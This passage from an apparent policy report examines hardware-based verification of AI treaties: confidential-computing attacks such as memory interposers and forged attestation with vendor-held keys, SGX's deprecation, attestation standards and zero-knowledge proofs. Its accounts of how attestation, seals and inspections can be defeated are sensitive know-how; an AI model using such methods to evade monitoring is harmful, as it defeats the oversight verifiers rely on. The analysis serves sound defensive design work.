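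A fix for future chips seems possible. *SecScale* (2024), an academic design for servers, is meant to detect both altered and replayed data. Intel's stronger mode already checks for altered data by storing a 28-bit tag with each piece of data. A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching the tag, but an attacker can still replay old data along with its matching tag. The tags also take up memory space otherwise used for correcting errors, so a cloud provider that turned the mode on would give up some reliability for partial protection against an attack it doesn't expect.

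Software can help a little. Intel suggests adding fresh random values to sensitive data each time a program writes it, so that the encrypted result changes. This takes extra storage, and developers have to rewrite the program. A and B could do that for a small inspection program, but could hardly do it for a complete AI serving system.

### Keys, firmware and the origin of the chips

Better memory encryption wouldn't protect one state from a vendor that worked for its rival. Johnson and colleagues write that Intel keeps a copy of a root key from each processor and uses it to issue the certificates needed for attestation. Servers with several processors generate new shared keys on site, but Intel's registration service receives those too. If the US government obtained Intel's copies, it could forge attestation reports without touching a server, and Chinese inspectors could search the entire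 building and find nothing wrong.

B would have to take NVIDIA's word that nobody had kept a copy of the GPU's own signing key or made a second chip with the same key.

Firmware depends on the vendor in the same way. NVIDIA's signature check stops a cloud provider from loading its own firmware, but it wouldn't stop a government working with NVIDIA. B could insist on a particular version but couldn't read the code to see what it does. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the driver's kernel module was the system's only open-source component.

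Signature checks can also fail without anyone's cooperation. Google found a flaw in AMD processors in February 2025, according to a timeline from the security blog Unmitigated Risk. A weak check on microcode, the processor's internal instructions, let an attacker load a malicious version.

All of this would be a serious problem for China as a verifier. American data centres typically use NVIDIA GPUs with Intel or AMD processors, all from American companies. China would be accepting signatures from companies under US law as evidence that the United States was keeping its promises. An American verifier would have the same problem at a Chinese data centre that uses Huawei chips.

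Using the verifier's own chips doesn't solve this. If a Chinese data centre ran on NVIDIA chips, the United States would have more confidence in the signing keys. But China would worry that the chips contained a hidden way to leak its model weights, and the United States would still have to worry about attacks like TEE.fail, because China would control the building.

A partial solution is to require signatures from two vendors, one from each side. Each vendor might lie for its own side, but a false claim would pass only if both lied for the same side. Secrecy gets worse if both chips handle the weights, because either vendor could then leak them. If each vendor has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that both will support a false claim is at most 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one could leak the weights is 19 per cent. Letting the second chip see only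 hashes and signatures would be safer. TEE.fail's use of a borrowed GPU report shows that the two chips also have to prove they are in the same machine.

### Is it good enough to begin with?

Harack is reasonable to think that confidential computing is probably enough to get verification started. It slows computing only slightly, and many data centres already have the hardware. Attackers need physical access, and *TEE Anchor* points out that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack. If inspectors from state B helped to guard state A's data centre, A would lose much of the advantage that owning it gives an attacker.

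A forged report also has to be consistent with the other evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, including whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, each of which could detect a violation independently. To hide a violation, A would have to evade all of them. That could deter a government that would lose something if the agreement collapsed, even if its engineers could defeat the chips.

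This argument is strongest for checking companies within one country. A company that wants to save money by serving a cheaper model probably won't open its servers and risk prosecution. The argument is weaker for a state that expects a large military advantage from cheating, and weaker still if B relies on attestation alone. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based layers to be vulnerable to circumvention until research advances substantially.

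Random inspection alone is likely to miss an interposer, partly because A can remove it beforehand. If A has one in use among the 1,250 servers, inspectors who open 50 at random have a 4 per cent chance of finding it, and no chance if A has already removed it. Seals make inspection much more effective, because a broken seal remains after the interposer is gone. If A has opened 100 of the servers since the last visit, inspectors who check 50 seals at random have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one broken.

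Seals can't undo anything A did before the inspectors arrived. If A copied a key last year, it will still work this year unless the vendor revokes it or A replaces the chip. So B would want new machines delivered under joint guard for anything important.

The main commercial remedy is instead to check where a server is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that ordinary attestation doesn't show this. They add a second signature from the company that runs the data centre, using a small security chip in the server, and tie both signatures to the same machine, so a customer can confirm that the program is running in a reputable company's building. They built a working version on Google Cloud.

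The scheme assumes that the cloud company won't attack its own machines, because the damage to its reputation and future revenue would exceed any gain. That is a reasonable assumption for Google and its paying customers, but not for state A, which owns the building and may value a secret military advantage more than the revenue of a cloud business. Having a joint inspectorate provide the second signature could preserve part of the scheme, but its security would then depend on the inspectors' control of the site.

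B could avoid most of these problems by testing A's model on a small cluster in a jointly guarded facility. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things that still need to be built. A single server with eight GPUs can hold many current models, so the facility could be one room that neither side can enter alone. If the room has no connection to the outside, even a chip with a hidden backdoor would have no easy way to send secrets out. Attestation would matter much less there, since both sides could watch the machines being set up. But B couldn't use the room to check what A's other 1,250 servers were doing.

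### Hardware designed for distrust

A treaty could also use hardware that neither side has to take on trust. The best-known proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). Baker and colleagues describe these as devices that both sides have vetted and that intercept data passing between AI chips to check it against the declared work. Some versions could fit onto existing hardware, but the strongest would require redesigning the hardware around the chip, and therefore the manufacturer's help.

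A separate device can be simpler than a GPU, which makes it easier to check. Both sides could read the design, then scan finished chips and compare their layout with it. Baker and colleagues still consider that comparison an open research problem. If it works but scanning destroys the chip, inspectors could scan a random sample. If 5 per cent of the chips in a batch had a backdoor, scanning 60 would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. A state that wanted to cheat would do better to tamper with only a few chips, so the system shouldn't let a few bad devices hide a large violation.

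The device also needs protection after installation. Banks already buy hardware security modules, small sealed computers that store keys and erase them if someone tries to open them. Protecting a whole AI server this way is harder because an eight-GPU server can give off more than 10 kW of heat, which requires a lot of cooling, and technicians have to replace failed parts. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as another open problem. A sealed monitoring device inside an ordinary server might be more practical, as long as A can't route data around the device.

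Some of these additions have commercial buyers, but usually for a version that falls short of what a treaty needs:

| Addition | Who wants it now | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a server's location | Blockchain projects that use TEEs | A second signer that the prover doesn't control |
| Attestation from two vendors | Apple | Vendors that one state can't control together |
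| Memory encryption that stops replay | Blockchain projects, probably | New processors |
| Sealed enclosures | Banks, for small modules | Enclosures that can cool AI servers |
| Joint guards and random inspection | No obvious commercial buyer | Rights of access in the agreement |
| FlexHEG devices | No obvious commercial buyer | Design, manufacture and testing by hostile experts |

Of the buyers of confidential computing, blockchain projects have the threat model closest to a treaty's. Many of them let anyone join with their own machine, so the machine's operator may well be the attacker. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on software from several such projects, including BuilderNet, which is part of the Ethereum system and handles millions of dollars a month, and Secret, a network with a market value of about $57 million.

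These sums are large enough to attract thieves but probably too small to make Intel or AMD redesign a server processor. After TEE.fail, several of the projects began adding location checks and lists of approved processors, which cost far less than new chips. Both remedies require the machines to be in buildings that the projects trust. A and B have no such building until they agree to guard one together.

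## What happens when a vendor drops the technology?

An agreement between countries A and B could rely on a chip feature that the vendor later stops making or supporting. Intel has already dropped one such feature, a TEE called Software Guard Extensions (SGX), from most of its PC chips. On large servers, Intel gave up SGX's counter tree to protect more memory.

With SGX, a developer puts only the sensitive part of a program in a protected area called an enclave, which can produce its own attestation report.

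Intel introduced SGX in 2015 in its sixth-generation Core processors for PCs, according to *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) by the security firm HardenedVault. In *From Data Protection to Competitive Edge*, the Intel executive Echevarria says SGX reached data centres in 2018. He recalls that customers mostly used it to protect things like encryption keys, and that integrating it took a fair amount of skill.

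The best-documented use of SGX on PCs was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray films. To get a licence, makers of player software had to protect the video in hardware during playback, and a CyberLink forum moderator wrote in October 2021 that SGX was the only method available. The studios wanted to stop the PC's owner from copying the film. Country B has much the same problem with country A, and in both cases the party that buys the chip isn't the one that wants the protection.

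### Intel removes SGX from PCs

Intel's 11th-generation desktop chips went on sale in March 2021, and their datasheet lists SGX as a deprecated technology. The 12th-generation datasheet lists it among features that are "no longer supported" (Intel, 2025).

Intel's datasheet for 11th-generation laptop processors has a section on SGX and does not list it as deprecated (Intel, 2022). But in a support article, Intel tells customers that SGX ended with the 11th generation. Anyone relying on SGX would have to check the exact model.

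The same support article confirms that PCs without SGX can't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. CyberLink, which makes the player PowerDVD, decided that supporting the format on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows was "no longer feasible". Its article *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advises customers to keep their 7th- to 10th-generation processors and to check every Windows or driver update before installing it, because an update could remove SGX support from a PC that still has it.

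Intel kept SGX in its server chips. In *Rising to the Challenge*, a post published no later than January 2022, the Intel executive Rao wrote that Xeon server chips were "full steam ahead" with it. When a customer, anand, asked on Intel's forum whether Xeon would lose SGX next, Intel's support staff replied that there were currently no plans to drop it on supported models, but that they couldn't comment on future roadmaps. That assurance may be enough for a company planning its next server purchase, but it is a weak basis for a treaty.

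### Intel closes the old attestation service

Under EPID, Intel's first attestation scheme, a verifier sent an enclave's report to an Intel server, which checked it and returned the result. If Intel shut down that server, nobody could check new reports this way, even from chips that still worked.

According to its *End of Life Announcement*, Intel limited access to the service's development version from 29 September 2024 and planned to close the whole service on 2 April 2025. Intel later confirmed that it had closed the service on that date. It said that many of the chips that used the service were past the end of their support period, and that newer chips worked only with the replacement, DCAP.

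With DCAP, the verifier downloads certificates, lists of revoked keys and details of current firmware, all signed by Intel, and checks the attestation itself. Intel publishes the DCAP software under an open-source licence, and customers can run their own attestation services. According to *Demystifying remote attestation by taking it on-chain*, a post on the Flashbots forum, this reduces reliance on Intel, whose old service could have censored users.

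But Intel has to keep signing new data. Most of it expires after 30 days, according to Automata, a company that automates the downloads. In 2025 Kimura, of the company Datachain, noticed that one of Intel's signing certificates would expire on 21 May and asked whether Intel would replace it in time. Intel did, but otherwise Datachain's system would have had to reject valid reports or accept an expired certificate.

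In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, an Intel moderator announced that two older versions of the replacement service's interface would also close, on 30 April 2026, six months later than Intel had planned.

### What it took to move

Secret Network, a private blockchain, used SGX to keep its users' data secret. In *New Enclave Attestation Method with ECDSA*, a request on the project's code site, a contributor asked the project to support Intel's newer attestation scheme. Intel was discontinuing the processors that Secret's operators used, and its newer server chips didn't work with EPID, the older scheme. Another contributor warned that changing an enclave isn't trivial when the network's encrypted data has to move too. Someone replied that the work would wait for a later release because "It's kinda a lot of work."

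The change eventually came in an upgrade that the Secret Network Foundation planned for 21 May 2024, a little over ten months before Intel closed the old service. According to the foundation's *Secret Network v1.13 upgrade*, the change also let operators use faster processors. Oasis, another blockchain project that uses SGX, told every operator on the old scheme to migrate.

Some of Secret's older machines kept working for a short time after the change of scheme. In late 2025, SCRT Labs' *Upcoming Network Upgrades* gave operators roughly two months to replace processors that Intel no longer supported. SCRT Labs then blocked machines with those processors in version 1.24.1.

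These projects could migrate because one group of developers could write an upgrade and ask everyone to install it. A and B would have a harder time because experts on both sides would need to review the new hardware and software, and either government could delay approval to win a concession on another issue.

### Why did Intel do it?

Intel probably dropped SGX from its PC chips mainly because demand there was weak. Rao explains that Intel moved its PC security plans towards technologies that suited its partners and the ways people use PCs. HardenedVault reports second-hand that Intel's official reason was the market. According to What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips*, few PCs have a disc drive. Intel kept SGX on servers, where Microsoft, Alibaba and IBM were all selling services built on it.

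What Hi-Fi? blames security flaws instead. SGX had many, and Intel maintains a table of security advisories that affect its attestation results. But Intel kept fixing SGX on servers, so the flaws alone can't explain why it dropped SGX from PCs. More likely, the flaws made SGX expensive to maintain, and too few PC customers wanted it to justify the expense.

The shift to isolating whole virtual machines explains even less about why Intel dropped SGX from PCs. Intel's newer technology for this, TDX, runs on Xeon servers, so it didn't replace SGX in laptops. TDX could eventually draw server customers away from SGX, because it lets them protect an ordinary operating system and its applications instead of rewriting a program around an enclave. For now, though, Intel has a reason to keep SGX on servers, because TDX itself uses SGX, according to Dark Reading.

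Server customers have already started to move away from SGX. After the WireTap attack on it, the blockchain project Phala told its operators to shut down their SGX machines and planned to use TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs instead.

### Depending on somebody else's customers

A vendor will usually keep a feature as long as it brings in more money than it costs. Suppose a feature costs $50 million a year to maintain and brings in $200 million in extra profit before that cost. An inspectorate can use it without paying anything. If commercial customers leave and that profit falls to $10 million, keeping the feature loses the vendor $40 million a year, and the inspectorate has to cover the loss or find an alternative. These figures are invented, but maintenance costs don't fall much when customers leave, because the vendor still has to test the feature on each new chip, fix its flaws and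 sign new certificates.

The spillover from commercial demand is worth less than it first seems, because it can stop at a time the verifier doesn't choose. Even customers who still care about security may move to a product that suits them better but lacks something a treaty needs.

A's government might also ask a domestic vendor to drop the feature and let everyone assume the reason was commercial. B would have trouble telling the difference, because vendors often retire products. The datasheets that list SGX as deprecated, for example, also list several unrelated features as deprecated.

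### Does the same thing happen to zero-knowledge proofs?

This argument was tested in the first seven months of 2026, when more than 100 crypto projects closed, went bankrupt or went silent, according to PYMNTS's *More Than 100 Crypto Projects Have Folded in 2026* (2026).

Two of the networks that closed that year were built with Matter Labs' software for zero-knowledge rollups. Live Bitcoin News reported that the wallet company Zerion had set 31 July as the last day its network, ZERϴ, would produce blocks. Igloo, the parent company of the Pudgy Penguins brand, shut down Abstract in October after it had cost the company tens of millions of dollars, according to *Pudgy Penguins parent firm shuts down its own blockchain* (Lyon, 2026).

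Matter Labs also planned to retire its first network, ZKsync Lite, in early 2026. This looks more like an ordinary product replacement than a result of the downturn. TodayOnChain's *ZKsync Lite to Shut Down in 2026 as Matter Labs Moves On* describes ZKsync Lite as a proof of concept from 2020 that a more capable network had superseded in 2023.

None of these closures took away a working proof system. Zerion and Igloo were customers for proofs, so their departure means less money for the companies that develop provers, but anyone with a copy of an open-source prover can still run it. A company's closure also doesn't affect the soundness of existing proofs, and a zero-knowledge verifier doesn't need a new certificate from the developer every 30 days.

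When a vendor drops the technology, maintenance stops. If the developers who repaired the verifier flaws of 2026 leave, the inspectorate has to find and fix the next flaw itself, or pay someone to. It would also have to adapt the prover to new models and GPUs. Anthropic released FlashProve as unmaintained code, so an inspectorate that adopted it would have to do this work from the start.

Losing commercial support hurts both technologies, but confidential computing much more. A zero-knowledge verifier is left with old software, while a verifier that uses SGX may be unable to check new attestation reports at all.

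### Treaties last longer than chips

Arms-control agreements often run for more than a decade, but Intel's 11th-generation desktop processors were available to order for less than two and a half years, according to the dates in The Shortcut's *Rocket Lake is dead*.

| Product or agreement | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's 11th-generation desktop chips, launch to last orders | March 2021 to August 2023 | 2 years 5 months |
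| SGX in new desktop Core chips | 2015 to March 2021 | Between 5 and 6 years |
| ZKsync Lite | 2020 to early 2026, as planned | About 6 years |
| Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 to 2001 | 13 years |
| New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons | 2011 to 2026 | 15 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to the present | 56 years |

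If new generations came out as often as they did for the desktop chips, an agreement as long as New START would span about six of them. This comparison exaggerates how soon the hardware would disappear, because server chips can stay in use long after vendors stop selling them. But A will want to replace its AI chips with faster ones anyway. NVIDIA announced a protected 72-GPU rack about three years after its first confidential GPU.

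An agreement that names a particular chip would soon be out of date. A better agreement would specify what the hardware must do and set up a procedure for approving new hardware. A couldn't install a new generation until both sides had approved it. That would give A a reason to cooperate with the review, but it would also let B slow down A's AI industry.

### Ways to reduce the risk

An inspectorate could write its software to run on chips from several vendors, including Intel and AMD. Whole-machine isolation makes this easier than SGX did, because the program needs fewer changes for each vendor. If each of two vendors had a 20 per cent chance of dropping the feature during the agreement, and their decisions were independent, the chance of losing both would be 4 per cent. The real chance is higher, because the vendors sell to the same customers and might lose them together. Each extra vendor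 also adds a system to review, with its own flaws. If B accepts a report from any approved chip, A can attack the weakest one.

**Open hardware.** With a published chip design, A and B could have the part made again after its first maker stopped producing it. They would still have to pay a factory and check that the finished chips matched the design. Doing this for a chip that competes with NVIDIA's best would be extremely expensive. It is more realistic for a small security chip or a monitoring device, which can use an older manufacturing process and doesn't have to get faster every two years. OpenTitan, a security-chip design developed by Google and several partners, is already public.

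**Long supply contracts.** The parties could pay a vendor to keep making a part, or buy spares before the last order date. If 5 per cent of servers fail each year, a site with 1,250 of them would need about 940 spares over 15 years. Buying that many AI servers would be unaffordable, and they would be obsolete long before the 15 years were up. A jointly guarded test room with ten servers would need about eight spares. The contract would also have to cover security fixes and the signing of certificates. When Intel closed its EPID attestation service, spare SGX processors wouldn't have helped anyone who still relied on it. A vendor's home government could still order it to break the contract.

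**Escrow.** A vendor could deposit its design documents, source code and signing keys with a third party, which would release them if the vendor ended support. Depositing the documents is fairly safe, but an extra copy of a signing key makes it easier for somebody to steal the key and forge reports. One solution is to split the key s between two parties, A and B. A receives a random number r, and B receives s − r, with both numbers wrapping around at a fixed limit. Neither number alone reveals anything about s, and A and B can sign jointly without ever reassembling the key. They could then renew expired certificates only if both agreed.

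Secret Network shows why escrow needs funding. SCRT Labs, its main developer, ended official support on 1 September 2026 (SCRT Labs' *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum*). The company promised in its *Signaling Proposal* to release the source code under a permissive licence, which would give the community roughly what an escrow agreement provides. A group called Secret3 prepared an upgrade to keep the network running. But the plan for taking it over, *Community Continuance of Secret Network (L1)*, concludes that continuing as before wouldn't work, because the network has to be financially viable for the people who manage it, run its machines and write its applications. An inspectorate that inherited a vendor's code and keys would need its own engineers, and it would be wise to hire them while the vendor's staff could still explain how everything worked.

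## Which existing standards could AI verification reuse?

Software written for one vendor's attestation reports has to be rewritten when the hardware changes, as Secret Network's developers found. A shared format reduces this work. Suppose four companies supply inspection software and the inspected sites use five kinds of chip. If each chip has its own report format, the suppliers have to write 20 translators in total. With a shared format, the chip makers write one exporter per chip and each supplier writes one reader, for a total of nine programs.

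A published standard also outlasts the first products that use it, although it can't keep a vendor's servers running. Developing a standard costs far less than designing an AI chip. Two engineers at a hypothetical $300,000 a year each could work on one for three years for $1.8 million.

Cloud customers already need to check machines from several vendors, so most of the attestation chain has a standard or a draft of one, but most claims specific to AI have neither.

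### The layers of attestation

The lowest layer ties a chip's identity to its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes a method for this called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). The chip starts with a built-in secret s₀. When it powers up, it takes a fingerprint h₁ of the first firmware program and computes s₁ = H(s₀, h₁), where H is a function that nobody can practically reverse. It then blocks access to s₀ until the next restart. The first program does the same for the second, computing s₂ = H(s₁, h₂), and so on. Each program derives a signing key from its secret and certifies the next program's key and fingerprint. If someone alters a program, the altered version gets a different secret, so it can't sign as the approved one.

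Another computer can then request the chip's measurements using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry body DMTF. The two sides agree on algorithms, the chip sends its certificates, and the other computer sends a random number. The chip signs its measurements together with that number, so A can't pass off an old reply as a new one. *Intel profile* (Beaney, 2025) covers Intel products that use DICE and SPDM.

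The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defined three roles in its 2023 *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. Under an AI agreement, A's server would be the attester and B's government the relying party. The verifier in this narrower sense is a service that B could run itself or leave to someone else.

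The evidence is sent as a signed list of claims. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an IETF standard from April 2025 by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines the format.

To judge the evidence, the verifier needs reference values (fingerprints of approved firmware and software) and endorsements (statements vouching for the device, usually from its manufacturer). The IETF's *CoRIM* (2026) defines a common format for both, but it isn't finished. Minutes from the IETF (2025) show that the request for a final working group review came before November 2025, and that companies were already building products that depended on the format. A year later, the 163-page draft was still in that review.

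The Confidential Computing Consortium contributes mainly software and shared definitions. It hosts Veraison, an open-source project for building verification services. Veraison's developers test the IETF formats as the working group writes them. B could base its own verifier on Veraison.

### Tracing one claim

Suppose A claims that an approved program is running in a confidential virtual machine with a particular GPU. On hardware that supports all these formats, B could check the claim as follows:

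1. B sends the virtual machine a random number of 8 to 64 bytes.
2. The virtual machine uses SPDM to get the GPU's certificates and signed measurements. A's host software carries the messages but can't change them without breaking the signatures.
3. The virtual machine puts the GPU's answers and B's number into a token, under a name taken from the GPU's certificate. The name can include the maker, the product and the serial number.
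4. The CPU signs a report containing the fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine, and the virtual machine sends both pieces of evidence to the verifier.
5. The verifier follows the certificates back to the two manufacturers' root keys, checks that the evidence is fresh, and compares the fingerprints with the reference values.
6. The verifier signs a verdict, which B's government uses to decide whether to accept the claim.

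*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) defines the token in step 3. Smith asked the working group to adopt it in August 2026 (*Call for adoption*), and the group had done so by the end of October. For step 6, *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a general format for verdicts. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, have drafted a version for Intel virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure.

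An agreement would have to specify which options it accepts. For example, the format that Poirier and his co-authors designed also has entries for older devices that can't attest to anything. Such an entry can contain just a vendor code and a device code, and B should reject it.

On the GPU side, the chain ends with the firmware and settings. SPDM's measurement categories include built-in code, firmware and its version, configuration, and the device's mode, such as debugging. A chip maker could put other information in the free-form entries, but no standard defines an entry for a model or an amount of computing.

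The CPU's report also identifies the program. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a format that can carry the hash of a stored file, so a token could include a hash of the weights. But B would still need evidence that the program loaded those weights, and an agreed way to compute the hash.

| What B wants to know | Format it could reuse | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
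| Which GPU is this, and what firmware does it run? | SPDM measurements in an EAT | SPDM published; token profile is a working-group draft |
| Is that firmware approved? | CoRIM | Working-group draft in final review |
| Where is the machine? | Geographic Attestation Results | Working-group draft |
| Which model is loaded? | Several competing proposals | Individual drafts only |
| How much compute did training use? | Apparently none | No draft found |

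### Drafts for AI models

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* document list had 14 active working group drafts on 26 November 2026, none with a title about AI models. At least six related individual drafts concerned AI models, their outputs or AI agents. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it, so these six show interest but not agreement.

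*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) is the draft closest to what B needs for checking answers. After answering a request, the program signs a receipt, typically smaller than a kilobyte, that contains fingerprints of the model, the question and the answer. The receipt also points to the CPU's attestation report, which B has to check separately.

Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the model's fingerprint doesn't prove that the program loaded that model, because the program itself fills in the receipt and could enter a false fingerprint. B would have to read the program's code before relying on the receipt, as with any other attested software. The current version also leaves out GPU attestation, and Tsyrulnikov forbids anyone to present a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode.

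Even the fingerprint needs a more precise definition. Tsyrulnikov allows three methods of computing it. In *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) recommend hashing the saved model file instead of the weights in memory. But the same weights saved in two file formats would then have two fingerprints, and an inspector who had recorded only one would wrongly reject the other.

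Messous and colleagues also propose claims about the training data, such as its identity, its region of origin and how strongly the training protected its privacy. They don't propose a claim about training compute and, judging by the titles, no other document on the working group's list does either.

A compute claim would need careful wording. By the 6ND formula, the training run in the earlier example took 6 × 10^24 operations. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate values and calculate them again later, which can add another 2ND and bring the total to 8 × 10^24. If the agreement sets a limit of 7 × 10^24, the run complies only if the repeated calculations are left out of the count. A standard would also have to specify whether failed runs count and how to add up work done at different sites.

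Other groups cover parts of a model's history. *Atlas* (2025), from Intel Labs, describes a pipeline that records and attests to the steps from training to deployment, using open provenance formats. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a system for detecting tampered photos and videos to models and datasets. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, tries to link everything from the training data to each output in one chain of signatures. B could reuse these formats for A's declarations. The signatures would show who made each declaration and that nobody has changed it since, but B would still need evidence that the declarations are true.

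### Zero-knowledge proofs have fewer formal standards

ISO/IEC 27565 (ISO/IEC, 2026) is an international standard that gives guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs to protect privacy, but it doesn't specify a proof system for neural networks. An ISO/IEC draft of the standard concentrates on proving personal attributes, such as being over a certain age, without revealing anything else.

The US standards agency NIST hasn't issued a standard for zero-knowledge proofs, but it is following the field "toward future useful standards". It has invited researchers to submit zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge, which show that the prover knows a secret number with some property. One of NIST's examples is proving knowledge of the two secret primes behind an RSA signing key. The invitation is part of a larger call for submissions on splitting secret keys among several parties. NIST asks for a specification,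 open-source code, test results and notes on patents. Researchers submitted previews in 2026.

The research group that advises the IETF on cryptography is also working on proofs of equally small statements. The IRTF's *Crypto Forum (cfrg) Internet Drafts* includes a specification of sigma protocols, which take three messages. In the classic example, the prover proves that they know x, given public values g and y = g^x in a group where finding x from y is impractical.

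1. The prover picks a random r and sends t = g^r.
2. The verifier sends a random number c.
3. The prover replies with s = r + cx, and the verifier checks that g^s = t · y^c.

A sigma protocol can need only a handful of numbers, while Sable's proof of one long text commits to about 600 billion values. A standard for sigma protocols would therefore cover very little of what an AI prover does.

ZKProof, an initiative of academics and companies, has a broader scope. It writes reference material on proof systems and wants to develop standards through its community. NIST worked with it from 2019 to 2024. In a talk, a NIST speaker argued that reference material can be useful even before a field is mature enough for a standard (NIST, 2023). That seems right for AI proofs, whose designs changed a great deal in 2026 alone.

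In practice, blockchain users have set the standards by choosing what they will accept. Ethereum's built-in instructions made BN254 a standard, and the Ethereum Foundation's security targets, measured with soundcalc, may become the standard for newer provers. Setting standards this way takes months instead of years. But many applications kept using BN254 despite its known weakness. A standards body could have set a date for retiring it, although it couldn't have enforced it.

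The two communities overlap. Maller worked for the Ethereum Foundation and the security company PQShield when she presented ZKProof's work to NIST in *Standards for Zero-Knowledge Proofs and their Relevance to the NIST Threshold Call* (2023).

For AI verification, it would probably be better to standardise what a proof claims before standardising the prover that produces it. FlashProve by default proves the model's top choice for one token, while Sable proves every token of a reply. A provider could describe either as proof that the model gave the answer. A short standard could define what "gave the answer" covers, including random sampling and permitted rounding, and leave developers free to improve their provers.

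### Chinese participation

Chinese companies take part in this work, most visibly Huawei. Wei Pan of Huawei co-wrote the RATS architecture and CoRIM. Messous, Ni and Liu also work at Huawei. Ni and Liu (2026) wrote *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a draft about giving AI agents verifiable identities. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent were early members of the Confidential Computing Consortium. Chinese government agencies are less visible, though people take part in the IETF as individuals, not as national delegates.

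China also has its own standards, including the Trusted Cryptography Module, a domestic counterpart to the Trusted Platform Module (the security chip found in most PCs), and GB/T 41388, a 2022 national standard on the basic security of trusted execution environments. The two sets of standards could still share a format. SPDM already supports the Chinese hash function SM3 alongside American ones, so a Chinese chip could report its measurements with China's preferred cryptography and B's software could still read them. Agreeing on whose endorsements count would be harder than agreeing on a format.

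### Do vendors' standards lock in trust in vendors?

Most of the people who write these formats work for companies that make or sell the hardware, including Intel, Arm, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A reasonable worry is that the formats assume everyone trusts those companies. Tsyrulnikov's draft, for example, names the hardware vendor as the endorser, and all its guarantees fail if the vendor's hardware or keys are compromised.

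A discussion at the IETF's November 2025 meeting supports this worry. A participant asked why vendors wouldn't release the rules they use to appraise their own chips. According to the minutes, the presenter cited intellectual property, and another participant also cited cost. The group has since adopted a draft that lets several verifiers divide the work, so that an NVIDIA service could appraise the GPU and an Intel service the CPU. That is convenient for a cloud customer, but B would be relying on the chip's maker to appraise its own chip, without seeing how it reached its verdict.

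Still, the formats don't require this arrangement. B can run its own verifier and insist on published reference values. An SPDM device can also hold up to eight certificate chains, so a joint inspectorate could add its own certificate after examining a GPU. The certificate would show that inspectors had approved that particular device, but not whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of the key. A format written for a treaty would have the same problem, because the problem comes from how the chip was made.

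The more serious consequence of leaving standards to vendors and their customers is that nobody writes one for recording everything a chip ran. A customer wants a receipt for its own request and doesn't care what else the machine did. Tsyrulnikov numbers the receipts, so B could notice if number 317 were missing from a sequence of 500. But if A ran a second copy of the program and never handed over any of its receipts, the first copy's numbers would have no gaps. To catch that, B would need a record of everything the chip ran, signed by something A can't bypass. The standards bodies could define the format of such a record quite cheaply, but somebody would still have to build the hardware that produces it.

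## Could regulation create buyers for verifiable claims about AI?

Few companies will pay for hardware that records everything a chip ran, or for proof of their own good behaviour, unless forced to, and a government can force them by law. If a company must satisfy a regulator before releasing a model or exporting a chip, it has a reason to buy evidence about that model or chip.

But the company will buy the cheapest evidence the regulator accepts. Suppose a signed declaration costs d, a proof that outsiders can check costs e, and the regulator rejects declarations with probability q. If each rejection costs the company F, the proof is worth buying only when e < d + qF. With invented prices of $50,000 for a declaration and $500,000 for a proof, and a $1 million fine, the regulator would have to reject more than 45 per cent of declarations before the proof was worth buying. If a rejection instead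 cost the company $100 million by keeping a product off the market, rejecting one declaration in 200 would be enough. A law's effect on demand depends on how much a company can lose and whether a declaration is enough to avoid the loss.

### The EU mostly asks for documents

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. Lawmakers amended it in May 2026, partly because the technical standards it depends on weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the current timetable:

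| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026, and marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market in August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring |
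| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other safety laws cover |

The EU AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including the amount of computing it used for training, and to notify the European Commission if that amount exceeds 10^25 operations. Companies therefore already have to calculate the number that a treaty limiting training would need. However, each company calculates this itself, and the Act doesn't require evidence that an outsider could check. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which gives companies a strong incentive to comply, but they can do so with documentation alone.

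The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it directly, so it has little need for a proof designed to hide the model.

The rule on marking comes closest to requiring technical evidence. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognize them as artificial. Anyone with the right software can look for the mark, but the mark needn't identify the model, and people can often remove it.

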